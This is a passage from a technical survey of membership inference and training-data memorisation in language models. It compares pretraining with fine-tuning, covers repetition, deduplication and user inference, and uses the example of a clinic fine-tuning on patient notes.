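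Liu and Ma (2024), in *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, give the optimiser a larger role in their explanation. When they trained small language models from scratch on Wikipedia text, the loss dropped sharply at the start of each epoch and then climbed gradually until the next. They produced a similar curve by using the Adam optimiser to minimise 10,000 simple quadratic functions, so the pattern doesn't depend on anything special about language models.

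Liu and Ma's explanation is partly that when software reshuffles the data between epochs, a few examples from the end of one epoch reappear at the start of the next. Their gradients reinforce Adam's running average of recent gradients, and the model takes larger steps. Liu and Ma also found that Adam's scaling of each weight's step can make an update raise the loss on later batches, which would explain the gradual climb. The climb was stronger when they set Adam to discount past gradient sizes faster.

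Few of the clinic's notes would appear twice in quick succession. The last ten batches of one epoch hold 80 notes in total, as do the first ten of the next, and on average the two sets would share only 1.6 notes. That overlap seems too small to cause a large drop in loss. It also couldn't keep the loss low for the rest of the epoch, and the loss did stay low in Howard and Whitaker's original run.

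Howard and Whitaker's experiment with a fixed data order is even harder to explain this way. The pattern nearly vanished when Liu and Ma stopped reshuffling, but in Howard and Whitaker's fixed-order run, the second-epoch loss on each batch depended on how high the learning rate had been when the model first trained on it. Memory of the individual batches explains this directly.

The optimiser account is also compatible with memorisation. In Liu and Ma's analysis, the loss on a batch falls sharply when the model updates on it, but the fall becomes visible only in the next epoch. Their account is most useful for explaining why the loss climbs within an epoch, which Howard and Whitaker's explanation doesn't cover.

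Forgetting could also produce some of that climb. Suppose the clinic reshuffles its notes before each epoch of 500 updates. On average, a note at the start of the second epoch was last used about 250 updates earlier, and a note at the end about 750. The model has had longer to forget the later notes, so the loss should rise during the epoch. In a fixed order the gap is always 500 updates, and the rise should disappear. If the clinic reverses the order each time, the gap grows from almost nothing to nearly 1,000 updates, and the rise should be steeper. Liu and Ma observed the pattern weaken in a fixed order and strengthen in a reversed one. Forgetting alone doesn't explain why Adam's settings matter so much, so both causes probably contribute.

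A model with a smooth loss curve may still expose individual training examples. According to Whitaker's companion report, the default schedule in a popular training library lowers the learning rate steadily to zero, which can blur the steps between epochs. A developer who trains for only one epoch will never see a step, because the software never measures the loss on a note it has already used.

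## Why one epoch of pretraining leaks less than one epoch of fine-tuning

Membership tests work better on fine-tuned models. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that fine-tuning datasets are much smaller and developers often train on them several times. Repetition can't explain the difference when both stages use each example once. Dataset size might explain it, but a smaller dataset also means a shorter run and usually a narrower subject. The learning rate and the available reference models also tend to differ between the stages.

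Few experiments vary these factors one at a time. The best-supported cause is that a short fine-tuning run ends before later updates undo much of each example's effect on the weights.

### Weak and strong tests on pretrained models

In 2024, Duan and colleagues ran their five tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained for about one pass over the Pile. Except on computer code, no test had an AUC above 0.6 or caught more than 3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

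Either pretraining leaves little trace of a text, or these tests were too weak to find it. Hayes and colleagues trained their thousands of GPT-2-style models so that they could run the likelihood-ratio attack, which compares a model's loss on a text with the losses of models that did and didn't train on it. Each attack used 128 reference models, about half of which had trained on any given text. Each model made one pass over roughly 20 tokens of web text per parameter, a ratio that an influential scaling study had found to make the best use of computing power.

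| Parameters | Training examples | AUC after one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

So one epoch of pretraining does leave a trace, though a faint one, and the weak tests probably missed some of it. In a related experiment, the attack assigned training texts an average membership probability of only 54%, and the probability for a single text typically varied by 14 percentage points between trained models.

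Hayes and colleagues had expected exposure to stay about the same, because the data grew in proportion to the model. They don't have a firm explanation for the jumps.

### How later updates wear down the trace

Suppose two training runs use the same batches in the same order, except in one update, where one run uses the note $x$ and the other uses a substitute. Just after that update, the two models' weights are a small distance $\delta$ apart, and this difference is the note's trace.

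On the next batch, the two models compute slightly different gradients because their weights differ. In a direction where the loss on that batch has positive curvature $\lambda$, the update brings the models closer together:

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (1-\eta\lambda)\,\delta_t$$

If training on the methotrexate note moved the weights away from values that suit the other notes, later updates partly move them back. After $T$ more updates, about $e^{-\eta\lambda T}$ of the original shift remains.

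If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.0005, an invented value, a note from the first of the clinic's 500 updates keeps 78% of its trace to the end of the epoch, and the average note keeps 88%. Hayes and colleagues' 140-million-parameter model needed about 55,000 updates for one epoch. At the same rate of fading, its average training example would keep 4% of its trace.

Real traces fade quickly at first and then more slowly. In their mid-training experiment, Banaei and colleagues scored the inserted texts at 24 checkpoints. A text's effect was at 68% of its largest measured value after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. If the effect had kept fading at its initial rate, only about 3% would have been left by then. The falling learning rate must account for some of the slowdown. Differences in curvature would also contribute, because training on other texts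 quickly corrects what they share with $x$ but takes longer to change its unusual details.

These percentages are upper limits, since the first checkpoint after a text's insertion came almost 500 updates late on average.

Other pretraining studies find that recent examples are easier to identify. Duan and colleagues tested one Pythia checkpoint on members from different points in the run. The AUC was slightly higher for the most recent members and declined to a plateau for earlier ones. They suggest that fine-tuning data may be more exposed because the model sees it last. But the effect was slight in their tests, so it can't account for the whole gap between pretraining and fine-tuning. With the stronger attack, Hayes and colleagues also found late examples easier to identify, although long texts were often more exposed too.

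The order of a model's pretraining texts can remain detectable after fine-tuning. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models by comparing the probability each model gave a pretraining text with that text's position in the pretraining run. In all but six, the chance of finding so strong a correlation in an unrelated model was around one in 100 million or less. The test pools many texts, and the probabilities of individual texts are very noisy, so the result doesn't mean that an observer could identify any one of them.

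Banaei and colleagues measured this persistence directly. After they applied OLMo's full post-training recipe to their model, 89% of the average effect of insertion remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, partly because post-training changed which texts had the strongest signal.

### Example order within fine-tuning

The last examples aren't always the most exposed, because a declining learning rate can protect them. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* includes a one-epoch run with a declining rate, in which exposure kept rising for a while after the rate peaked. Later examples were more recent, and the updates were still large. Then the updates became too small to leave much of a trace. Shuffling the order of the parts of the training data gave the same pattern, so easier texts in some parts didn't cause it.

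The same two influences explain why Banaei and colleagues' early and late texts ended up about equally exposed. The peak effect was 0.084 per token for texts inserted before update 4,000 and 0.022 for texts inserted after update 20,000. By the end of training, 21% of the early texts' effect remained, compared with 82% of the late texts', which left about 0.018 per token in both cases. Because these final effects are so similar, an auditor who tested only the finished model might wrongly conclude that no forgetting had occurred.

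This balance depends on the schedule. If the clinic used a constant rate, its last notes would probably be the most exposed.

### Dataset size relative to model size

A smaller dataset can leak less than a larger one. Hayes and colleagues trained 140-million-parameter models for one epoch on between 50,000 and 10 million examples. The AUC peaked at 0.753 with about one million examples and was below 0.7 at both extremes.

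The low result for small datasets may come from training from scratch. With 128 examples per batch, an epoch of 50,000 examples takes about 390 updates, by which point a model that started from random weights has barely begun to learn language. A fine-tuning run of the same length starts from a model that already predicts text well, so the small-dataset result may not apply to it. Still, Orhan's barely pretrained copy of GPT-J could recognise sentences after seeing them once, so a model can retain a trace of an example even with little pretraining.

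Hayes and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter models for one epoch on 2.2 million examples and for two epochs on 1.1 million. Comparing the runs separates the effect of dataset size from that of repetition. Halving the dataset made almost no difference to the AUC until the second epoch.

Larger models also leaked more when Hayes and colleagues fixed the dataset at 8.3 million examples and trained models from 10 million to one billion parameters. They exposed more members at every false positive rate plotted. This suggests that spare capacity increases the leak, and a model being fine-tuned usually has a great deal of spare capacity. If the clinic's 4,000 notes average 500 tokens, they contain 2 million tokens, so a 7-billion-parameter model would have 3,500 parameters per token. The models in the table had one parameter for every 20 tokens. The clinic's ratio is far outside the range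 of these experiments, so the trend is only suggestive.

Duan and colleagues also attribute pretraining's lower leakage to a growing ratio of data to parameters. They tested successive Pythia checkpoints on members from each checkpoint's latest 100 updates. The AUC rose over the first few thousand updates and then gradually declined. Forgetting can't explain the decline, because the members were always recent. However, Pythia's learning rate was also falling for most of the run, which would make each new example change the model less.

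### Learning rate and batch size

Under plain gradient descent, an example's contribution to an update is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Hayes and colleagues pretrained with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and batches of 128. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* used batches of 16, with a peak rate of 0.0002 for one set of medical questions and 0.00001 for two other datasets. An example's weight in the update was therefore about five times as large as in pretraining for the medical questions and about a quarter as large for the other two datasets, so fine-tuning doesn't consistently give each example more weight.

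A higher learning rate doesn't guarantee more leakage when the datasets differ. The model was fine-tuned on the medical questions at the higher rate, but they were the hardest of the three datasets to attack.

In image classifiers, a low learning rate may even make fine-tuning leak less than pretraining. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found fine-tuned ResNet-50 models consistently harder to attack than models trained from scratch, and attributed this to smaller learning rates and gradients. However, image classifiers usually train from scratch for many epochs, so this result doesn't compare a single epoch of each.

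The largest unexplained difference in Hayes and colleagues' results also seems to involve the learning rate. A 140-million-parameter model trained for one epoch on about 7 million examples had an AUC of 0.678, while the same kind of model trained on the same amount of data had an AUC of 0.573 after the first epoch of a ten-epoch run. Hayes and colleagues suspect that substantially different learning rates caused the gap.

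Their standard learning-rate schedule rises to a peak and then declines to a tenth of it. If the longer schedule covered all ten epochs, its rate was still about 98% of the peak after the first, so the higher rate went with the weaker signal. This is the opposite of what the formula for a single update predicts. One possible reason is that large updates late in a run erase recent traces faster. They may also make the loss on any given text vary more between training runs, which makes the comparison with reference models noisier.

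If so, a checkpoint from early in a long run can understate the leak from a finished one-epoch run. The evidence is thin, because the 44-million-parameter model showed no such effect halfway through its two-epoch run. The exact shape of the learning rate's decline seems to matter little, since the AUC was 0.676 with a linear schedule and 0.675 with a cosine schedule.

### Breadth of the data

A pretraining set mixes many kinds of text, and a trace of the same size can be much easier to detect in one kind than in another. Banaei and colleagues inserted posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and research papers from arXiv. The average effect per token was similar, but the AUC was 0.962 for the posts and 0.718 for the papers. At a false positive rate of 1%, with a separate threshold for each kind, they detected 52.0% of the posts and 5.5% of the papers.

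The difference comes from the spread of the scores. The posts are short and often formulaic, so their scores vary less for reasons unrelated to membership. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv papers, and what the model learned from them may have made the scores of individual papers even less distinct.

An observer can use one threshold suited to clinical notes on the clinic's model, but will miss many members of a pretraining set by applying a single threshold to all kinds of text. Narrow data can also make a member harder to detect, however, because the model learns much of the same information from similar notes. It isn't clear which effect is larger without an experiment that varies only the breadth of the training data.

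### The missing reference model

Part of the apparent gap between the stages arises because observers lack good reference models for pretrained models. An ideal reference would have trained on the same kinds of text but not on the same texts, and such models are hard to find because developers collect much of their data from the same web. Duan and colleagues tried eight reference models. Even the best, a 3-billion-parameter StableLM model, worked poorly, as did averaging the scores from all eight.

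Banaei and colleagues show how much the reference can matter by attacking a single model in four ways:

| Reference | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (loss alone) | 0.519 |
| Checkpoint from just before the mid-training stage | 0.603 |
| Model trained on the original data in a different order | 0.745 |
| Near-exact copy without the inserted texts | 0.767 |

The trace in the model was the same each time. The earlier checkpoint corresponds to the base model in fine-tuning, but it was a poor reference here because another 50 billion tokens of training had changed the model's predictions in many ways unrelated to the inserted texts. A short fine-tuning run changes the base model's behaviour less, so the base model should be a closer match to the fine-tuned model.

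### Comparing the two stages fairly

It would be misleading to compare Duan and colleagues' AUCs of 0.5 to 0.6 directly with the 0.895 that Ilić and colleagues reached after one epoch of fine-tuning GPT-2-XL on news. Duan and colleagues' results come from a loss test on pretrained models, while Ilić and colleagues' test also used the base model as a reference.

Hayes and colleagues gave the attacker 128 purpose-built reference models, but their highest AUC after one epoch of pretraining was still only 0.753. Ilić and colleagues found a larger leak from fine-tuning with one freely downloaded reference model, so a stronger attack can't explain why fine-tuning looked worse. However, the models and texts differ, and other fine-tuning experiments found much less leakage. German and colleagues' AUCs after one epoch of fine-tuning on tables were about the same as those for the pretrained models,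 although their attacks didn't use the base model as a reference.

A cleaner experiment would start from one model and choose texts by coin flip, as Banaei and colleagues did. It would insert the chosen texts once into a long pretraining stage and once into a short fine-tuning run, then attack both resulting models using equally close reference models.

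## Repetition inside and before a single epoch

An epoch uses every entry in a dataset once, but the same text can appear in several entries. If the clinic's software saved one note ten times, a single epoch would train the model on that note ten times, as many as ten epochs would for a note saved once. The clinic's notes also repeat one another less exactly, and the base model's pretraining may have included some of the same text.

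How much a repetition adds depends on what the two texts have in common. The earlier calculation split a note's gradient into the average over the clinic's notes and a part particular to the note. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, use three parts:

$$g_x = \mu + \delta_z + \xi_x$$

Here $\mu$ is common to all the texts, $\delta_z$ is common to every version of the same content $z$, and $\xi_x$ belongs to the exact wording. In the running illustration, a note's own term was 100, of which 30 came from what all the notes share. Suppose the three parts are orthogonal, with the content contributing 50 and the wording 20. At a learning rate of 0.001 and one note per batch, replacing an unrelated note with an exact copy of $x$ lowers the loss on $x$ by an extra 0.07, and replacing it with a reworded version lowers the loss by an extra 0.05. Another patient's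 note on the same template lowers the loss no more than an unrelated note would.

| What recurs | Example at the clinic | What each recurrence reinforces |
|---|---|---|
| The whole text | A note saved twice | Everything particular to the note |
| Most of the text | A note copied from the last visit with a few changes | The details that stayed the same |
| A template | Headings and stock phrases | Only what all the notes share |
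| One fact | A phone number in notes on different visits | The number and its usual context |
| One person | Notes from a patient's many visits | What is typical of that patient's notes |
| A text from pretraining | A published case report | Text that the base model may already predict well |

The extra 0.07 applies only to early copies. Each copy lowers the loss, which shrinks the gradient, so the tenth copy adds less than the first.

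### Exact copies

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured the effect of repeating a text within a single epoch. They used *canaries*, artificial texts planted in training data to measure leakage. They generated 200 passages of 100 tokens each, flipped a coin to decide which to plant in a collection of 100 public-domain books, and trained GPT-Neo 1.3B on the books for one epoch. A test that compared the model's loss with Llama-2 7B's had an AUC of 0.61 when each planted canary appeared once and 0.96 when each appeared ten times.

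Because the canaries were newly generated, the 0.61 is a fairly clean estimate of how detectable a new text is after a model trains on it once. A test that used the base model as its reference might have detected more. Model size also mattered a great deal. With ten copies, the AUC was only 0.61 for the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo and close to 1 for the 2.7-billion-parameter version.

The same pattern appears in pretraining. *Hubble* (2025) randomly inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data at controlled frequencies. Membership tests improved consistently as the number of copies rose, and worked best on texts with 256 copies.

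Earlier work had relied on duplicates already in web data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated large amounts of text from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and looked for passages from the training data. A passage with ten copies in the data turned up about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, instead prompted models with the beginning of a training text. More copies of the text, larger models and longer prompts each made an exact continuation more likely.

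The probability of generating a training sequence can grow much faster than the number of copies because the model has to get every token right. If repetition raises the probability of each token in an eight-token secret from 0.2 to 0.4, the probability of the whole secret rises 256-fold.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel also tested whether membership scores could pick out the training passages among the generated text. Based on the AUC, they describe the results for passages with a single copy in the training data as close to chance. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best score identified about 10% of those passages, 100 times the rate from guessing. Although these passages were unusual because the model had already reproduced them, this is another case where the AUC doesn't show that some examples are exposed.

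### Secrets planted at six frequencies

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) controlled the number of copies during fine-tuning. They added 800 secrets (email addresses and phone numbers) to 75,000 other training examples and repeated each secret's example 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. After training, they prompted the model with the text that came before each secret and counted a success if the secret appeared in the output.

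They trained four models of one to two billion parameters for three epochs using LoRA, so a secret with one copy appeared up to three times during training. The table shows the percentage of secrets the models reproduced after ordinary training, averaged over three runs.

| Copies in the data | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations (at most) | 3 | 6 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 150 |
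| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8 | 9.1 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 100 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 64.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 61.7 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 45.8 |

With one copy of each secret, only Gemma-2-2B reproduced any, with a success rate of 0.8%, or about five in 600 attempts. Ten copies were enough to expose most of the secrets in two of the models.

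Each frequency had its own set of secrets, so some of the rise could have come from differences between the sets. To check, Noor and colleagues planted the same 50 secrets in Gemma-2-2B at five of the frequencies. The success rate rose from zero with one copy to 36% with five copies, 90% with ten and 98% with fifty, so repetition was the main cause.

Models can reproduce a secret that has only one copy, despite the zeros in the table. In a separate audit, where Noor and colleagues chose each model's training settings for good task performance, the models reproduced between 0.3% and 29.8% of single-copy secrets. Gemma-3-1B had the highest rate, although it had reproduced none of them in the main experiment, and its rate varied widely between training runs. VaultGemma went from 0% to 95.8% at ten copies. Its developers had pretrained it with differential privacy, but that guarantee covers only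 the pretraining data.

Noor and colleagues also ran a membership test, which gave AUCs between 0.51 and 0.74 in the main experiment. They pooled all six frequencies, so these AUCs can't be used to tell how detectable a secret was after one copy.

### Near-copies and templates

Shilov and colleagues also planted altered versions of their canaries, and expressed the effect of each altered version as a fraction of an exact copy's effect:

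$$\rho = \frac{\nu - 1}{n - 1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of versions planted, including the original, and $\nu$ is the number of exact copies that would have given the same AUC. Each original was planted with nine near-copies ($n = 10$), each with 10 of the 100 tokens replaced. The AUC was 0.92, the same as for about 6.8 exact copies ($\nu \approx 6.8$), so each near-copy was worth (6.8 − 1)/9, or about 0.65 of an exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, a near-copy was still worth 0.19. The fractions were similar for three newer models.

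Shared wording mattered more than shared meaning. Each paraphrase of a canary by another language model had between 0.13 and 0.34 of the effect of an exact copy. A version with 15 tokens replaced at random had 0.43 of the effect, even though the replacements damaged its meaning.

Kazdan and colleagues compared the gradients of 1,000 web documents with those of altered and translated versions. In weak models, a document's gradient was often no closer to its translation's gradient than to an unrelated document's. In more capable models it was consistently closer, so a translated or reworded note might add more to the original's exposure as models improve.

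However, Kazdan and colleagues measured gradients and did not test membership inference. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that gradient similarity also varies with the model state. In that experiment, repeated phrases and shared vocabulary explained 77% of the variation in gradient alignment between artificial datasets. This result is closer to what Shilov and colleagues found.

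Templates also produce near-copies. Shilov and colleagues give the example of Wikipedia articles about French communes, which are almost identical apart from the commune's name and a few details. But a template doesn't expose its members the way altered canaries do. When the coin flip excluded a canary, it excluded all its versions, so anything the versions shared was evidence of membership. The clinic's held-back notes, however, use the same template as its training notes. Fine-tuning makes the headings easy to predict in both groups, so the evidence of membership is in the parts that vary.

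Suppose 60 of a note's 100 tokens belong to the template, and training on the note lowers the average loss on the other 40 by 0.10 more than training on a substitute would have. Averaged over the whole note, the difference is only 0.04. An observer who knows the template can recover the 0.10 difference by scoring the 40 tokens alone. This also removes the variation caused by some notes containing more of the template than others.

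### One fact in many records

A patient's phone number can recur in notes that have little else in common. A search for duplicate notes won't find this repetition, but training can still reinforce the number.

Shilov and colleagues tested something similar by cutting canaries into pieces and scattering the pieces through the training data. Together, a canary's pieces were worth 0.48 of an exact copy when each was 20 tokens long, and 0.31 when each was 10. The model therefore learned something from the pieces even though it never saw them side by side. A phone number may be shorter than 10 tokens, so the clinic can't estimate its own risk from these figures.

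Repetition of this kind can expose a fact without exposing any particular record. If ten training notes contain the patient's number, the model may also predict it well in an eleventh note that the clinic held back from training. A membership test could then wrongly identify the eleventh note as training data, but the model would still have leaked the number.

### Many records from one person

An observer who doesn't have the exact training notes may want to know whether the clinic fine-tuned on any of a patient's notes. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) call this attack *user inference* in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*. Their observer has other texts by the same person and averages the change in log-probability between the base model and the fine-tuned model across those texts.

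A person's many records can together produce a larger signal than one record does. Suppose two notes about the same patient typically have an inner product of 45, compared with 30 for two notes about different patients. Each training note about the patient then lowers the loss on a new note about that patient by an extra 0.015. Twenty such notes would lower it by an extra 0.30 if the effect didn't shrink with each note, which is more than four times the 0.07 from training on a single note.

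Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues derive an upper limit on the observer's average score, assuming that both models match their data perfectly:

$$\bar T_u \leq \alpha_u\,\chi^2(D_u \,\|\, D_{-u})$$

$\alpha_u$ is the share of the fine-tuning data that comes from person $u$, and the $\chi^2$ term measures how different that person's texts are from everyone else's. A patient with 40 of the clinic's 4,000 notes has a share of 0.01. For an equally distinctive patient with four notes, the limit is a tenth as high.

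They tested the method on GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, fine-tuning on data from some people and holding out others. The AUC was 0.88 for senders of Enron emails, 0.66 for news websites, which they treated as people, and 0.56 for Reddit users. This order fits the formula, because the Enron set had only 136 senders and their emails contained distinctive signatures. Even with a single email, the observer had an AUC of 0.73. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the full Enron test identified only 4.4% of the senders. With so few people, that threshold allows no false positives, so the figure is very noisy.

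Short recurring strings increased exposure. When the researchers inserted the same five tokens into every document from a news website, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.69. A clinic that ends each doctor's notes with a personal sign-off could expose its doctors in this way, even if the patients differ from note to note.

On the news data, the attack also reached 95% of its final AUC after only 5% of the fine-tuning. That point fell within the first epoch unless the run lasted 20 epochs or more. Stopping early would therefore have protected people very little, and the model was still improving.

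Model size made almost no difference to user inference, with an AUC of 0.66 for the small model and 0.65 for one with 1.3 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues' result for exact copies was very different, probably because user inference depends on what a person's texts have in common, which even a small model can learn.

### Texts the base model has already seen

If the base model trained on a text in pretraining, it often predicts that text better. When it does, the errors that drive learning are smaller when the text appears again in fine-tuning, and so is the own term.

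Earlier training can also distort a membership test. Suppose that pretraining on a published case report lowered the report's loss from 1.46 to 1.26, and fine-tuning on it lowers the loss further to 1.16. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model shows the 0.10 drop due to fine-tuning. Someone who looks only at raw loss might instead compare the report with a similar one that neither stage used, whose loss is still 1.46. They would find a difference of 0.30, of which 0.20 comes from pretraining.

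Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues struggled to find fine-tuning data that wasn't already in GPT-Neo's pretraining set. They argue that this overlap can only have weakened their attack, because earlier training on the same text leaves less room for fine-tuning to lower the loss. Their argument is reasonable for a test that subtracts the base model's loss. It doesn't hold for a raw loss test if pretraining included the members but not the non-members, as may have happened in Zhang and colleagues' one-epoch experiment.

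Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text from pretraining. A blog post, *Large Language Models Memorise Their Training Data*, describes research in which fine-tuned models reproduced far more text from copyrighted books than earlier studies had found. A model may therefore have learned a passage during pretraining even if it reproduces it only after fine-tuning.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by using newly generated texts, as Shilov and colleagues did, or texts written after the base model's developers collected their data. The experimenter still has to choose the members at random.

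### Second epochs and deduplication

A second epoch shows the model every note again, whereas a duplicate entry repeats only the duplicated note. In Hayes and colleagues' two-epoch pretraining run, the second pass made members easier to detect on average. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled how often the model generated training passages, regardless of how many copies each passage had. The passages it already generated most often therefore had the largest absolute increase.

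Doubling the number of copies seems to have a larger effect. If the 1,000-fold increase from one copy to ten followed a steady power law, the model would generate a sequence about eight times as often with each doubling. Natural duplicates may exaggerate the effect, because they tend to come with near-copies. In SlimPajama, a large web dataset already deduplicated at the document level, Shilov and colleagues found that 100-token passages with about 1,000 exact copies also had, on average, about 4,000 near-copies that differed by at most 14 token edits. Near-copies probably caused some of the leakage that earlier studies attributed to exact copies.

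Removing exact copies still greatly reduces how much training text a model reproduces. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel compared two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on an ordinary web dataset and the other on a version without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples of generated text, the first model reproduced 1,427,212 different training passages and the second 68,090, about a twentieth as many. But the best membership score identified the passages that the second model did reproduce almost as well, with an AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.88 for the first.

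An exact-match filter can miss near-copies that expose a text almost as much as exact copies do. In an earlier version of their study, *Mosaic Memory* (2024), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model for one epoch. The AUC was 0.59 for one copy of a canary and 0.90 for ten. When they changed four evenly spaced tokens in nine of the ten copies, the AUC was still 0.86, although the longest passage that any two versions shared was 41 tokens on average, too short for a 50-token filter to catch.

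Removing exact copies only partly protected against user inference. About 11% of the news articles in the user inference study had an exact copy from the same website, and removing the copies lowered the attack's AUC from 0.66 to 0.59. The attack reached an AUC of 0.88 on Enron emails that contained no exact duplicates.

Limiting each person's contribution worked better. For the artificial news sources with a shared string, cutting the number of documents from 100 to 5 lowered the AUC from 0.77 to almost chance. The clinic could similarly cap notes per patient, though it might then have too few to train a useful model.

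Some sensitive text should stay out of the training data even if it appears only once. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) gives passwords and medical records as examples. The clinic also can't undo the base model's earlier exposure to a text by cleaning its own files. If the base model's developers published their pretraining data, the clinic can search it for matching text. Otherwise, it can only test the base model for memorization before fine-tuning, and finding little wouldn't rule out earlier exposure.

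## Fine-tuning data that differs from the pretraining data

Even if the base model never trained on the clinic's notes, it may have trained on similar text. Notes written in full sentences resemble the pretraining data more than notes written in shorthand do. There are reasonable arguments for expecting either kind of note to expose patients more after one epoch.

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar text may expose individual examples more, because the model predicts such text badly, so the gradients are larger and each example has a larger effect on the model. However, much of what the model learns from an unfamiliar example could be about the new domain, which also improves its predictions on held-out examples. The size of that improvement varies from example to example, and this variation can hide the effect of training on any one of them. With familiar data, the model has little left to learn about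 the domain, so the effects of individual examples may be easier to detect.

Both arguments could be right. Suppose the membership signal of 0.07 from the running illustration applies to the shorthand clinic, and the signal at the full-sentence clinic is half as large, at 0.035. The observer subtracts the base model's loss. At the shorthand clinic, the model learns the abbreviations during the epoch, which lowers the loss on some notes much more than on others, so the differences have a spread of 0.1, compared with 0.03 at the full-sentence clinic. The earlier formula then gives an AUC of 0.69 for the shorthand notes and 0.80 for the full-sentence notes, even though the shorthand notes have the larger signal.

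The observer could use a better reference model, one fine-tuned on other notes from the same clinic. This model has also learned the abbreviations, so most of that variation cancels. If the spread falls to 0.03 at both clinics, the AUC is 0.95 for the shorthand and still 0.80 for the full sentences. Changing only the reference model has reversed which clinic has the higher AUC.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data in one benchmark

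Marek and colleagues ran the most direct comparison so far. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a model pretrained on the Pile. Four datasets contained kinds of text found in the Pile: books from its training data, books held out from the same collection, held-out GitHub code and held-out Enron emails. Two differed from the pretraining data: SAMSum, a set of English dialogues with summaries, and German Wikipedia.

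To check this division, the researchers used a separate model to turn passages into vectors and computed the Wasserstein distance between each dataset and the parts of the Pile. The Wasserstein distance is roughly how far one set of vectors would have to move to match another. The average distance was between 0.017 and 0.020 for the familiar datasets, 0.025 for SAMSum and 0.056 for German Wikipedia.

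They trained on each dataset in four ways: updating all the weights, updating only the last layer, using LoRA, and using prefix tuning, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains extra vectors that the model processes before the text. Some runs also clipped the gradients and added noise to provide differential privacy. In those runs, adding or removing one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small additive term, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

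The strongest attack was RMIA, which used a reference model fine-tuned in the same way on a different split of the same data. A second attack compared the fine-tuned model's loss with the base model's, and a third, Min-K%, used no reference model. The table shows AUCs averaged over the datasets and training methods.

| Attack | Privacy noise | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest attack | None | 1.00 | 0.98 |
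| Base model as reference | None | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Min-K% | None | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Strongest attack | ε = 8 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Base model as reference | ε = 8 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that risk rises as the fine-tuning data becomes more similar to the pretraining data, and that this similarity is the main driver. Four of the five rows fit that conclusion, but the averages leave out a lot of detail.

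### Results without privacy noise

The strongest attack can't show whether ordinary training exposes one kind of data more than the other, because its AUC was 1.00, the maximum, in 23 of the 24 combinations of dataset and training method.

The larger gap, 0.97 against 0.88, comes mostly from LoRA. Without the LoRA runs, the averages are 0.98 and 0.95. The most extreme case is LoRA on SAMSum, where comparison with the base model gave an AUC of 0.51, about the same as guessing. The strongest attack reached 0.86 on the same combination, so training had left a detectable trace, but the base model was a bad reference for finding it.

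The second argument predicts this if the model learned a lot about the domain, and the losses suggest that it did. The next table gives Pythia-1B's loss on each dataset before fine-tuning and how far the loss on held-out text fell during fine-tuning. A negative number means the loss rose. The last two columns are averages over the four training methods without privacy noise.

| Dataset | Distance from the Pile | Starting loss | Fall in held-out loss | AUC with base model as reference |
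|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, already in pretraining | 0.017 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| GitHub code | 0.018 | 1.54 | −0.04 | 0.97 |
| Books, held out | 0.019 | 3.01 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Enron emails | 0.020 | 2.39 | −0.01 | 0.98 |
| SAMSum dialogues | 0.025 | 2.75 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.056 | 2.73 | 0.17 | 0.93 |

German Wikipedia leaked more than SAMSum, even though it is more than twice as far from the Pile and distance alone would predict that it leaks least. The fall in held-out loss fits the AUCs better than distance does. The model improved most on SAMSum, where the attack did worst, and second most on German Wikipedia, where the attack did second worst. Six datasets are too few to establish a rule, especially as the length of training may have differed between them. But the pattern suggests that how much the model learns about a domain matters more to this attack than how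 far the domain is from the pretraining data.

The starting losses also cast doubt on whether the benchmark tests the first argument at all. That argument assumes that unfamiliar text has a higher loss, yet the books had the highest. The average loss on a kind of text has two parts:

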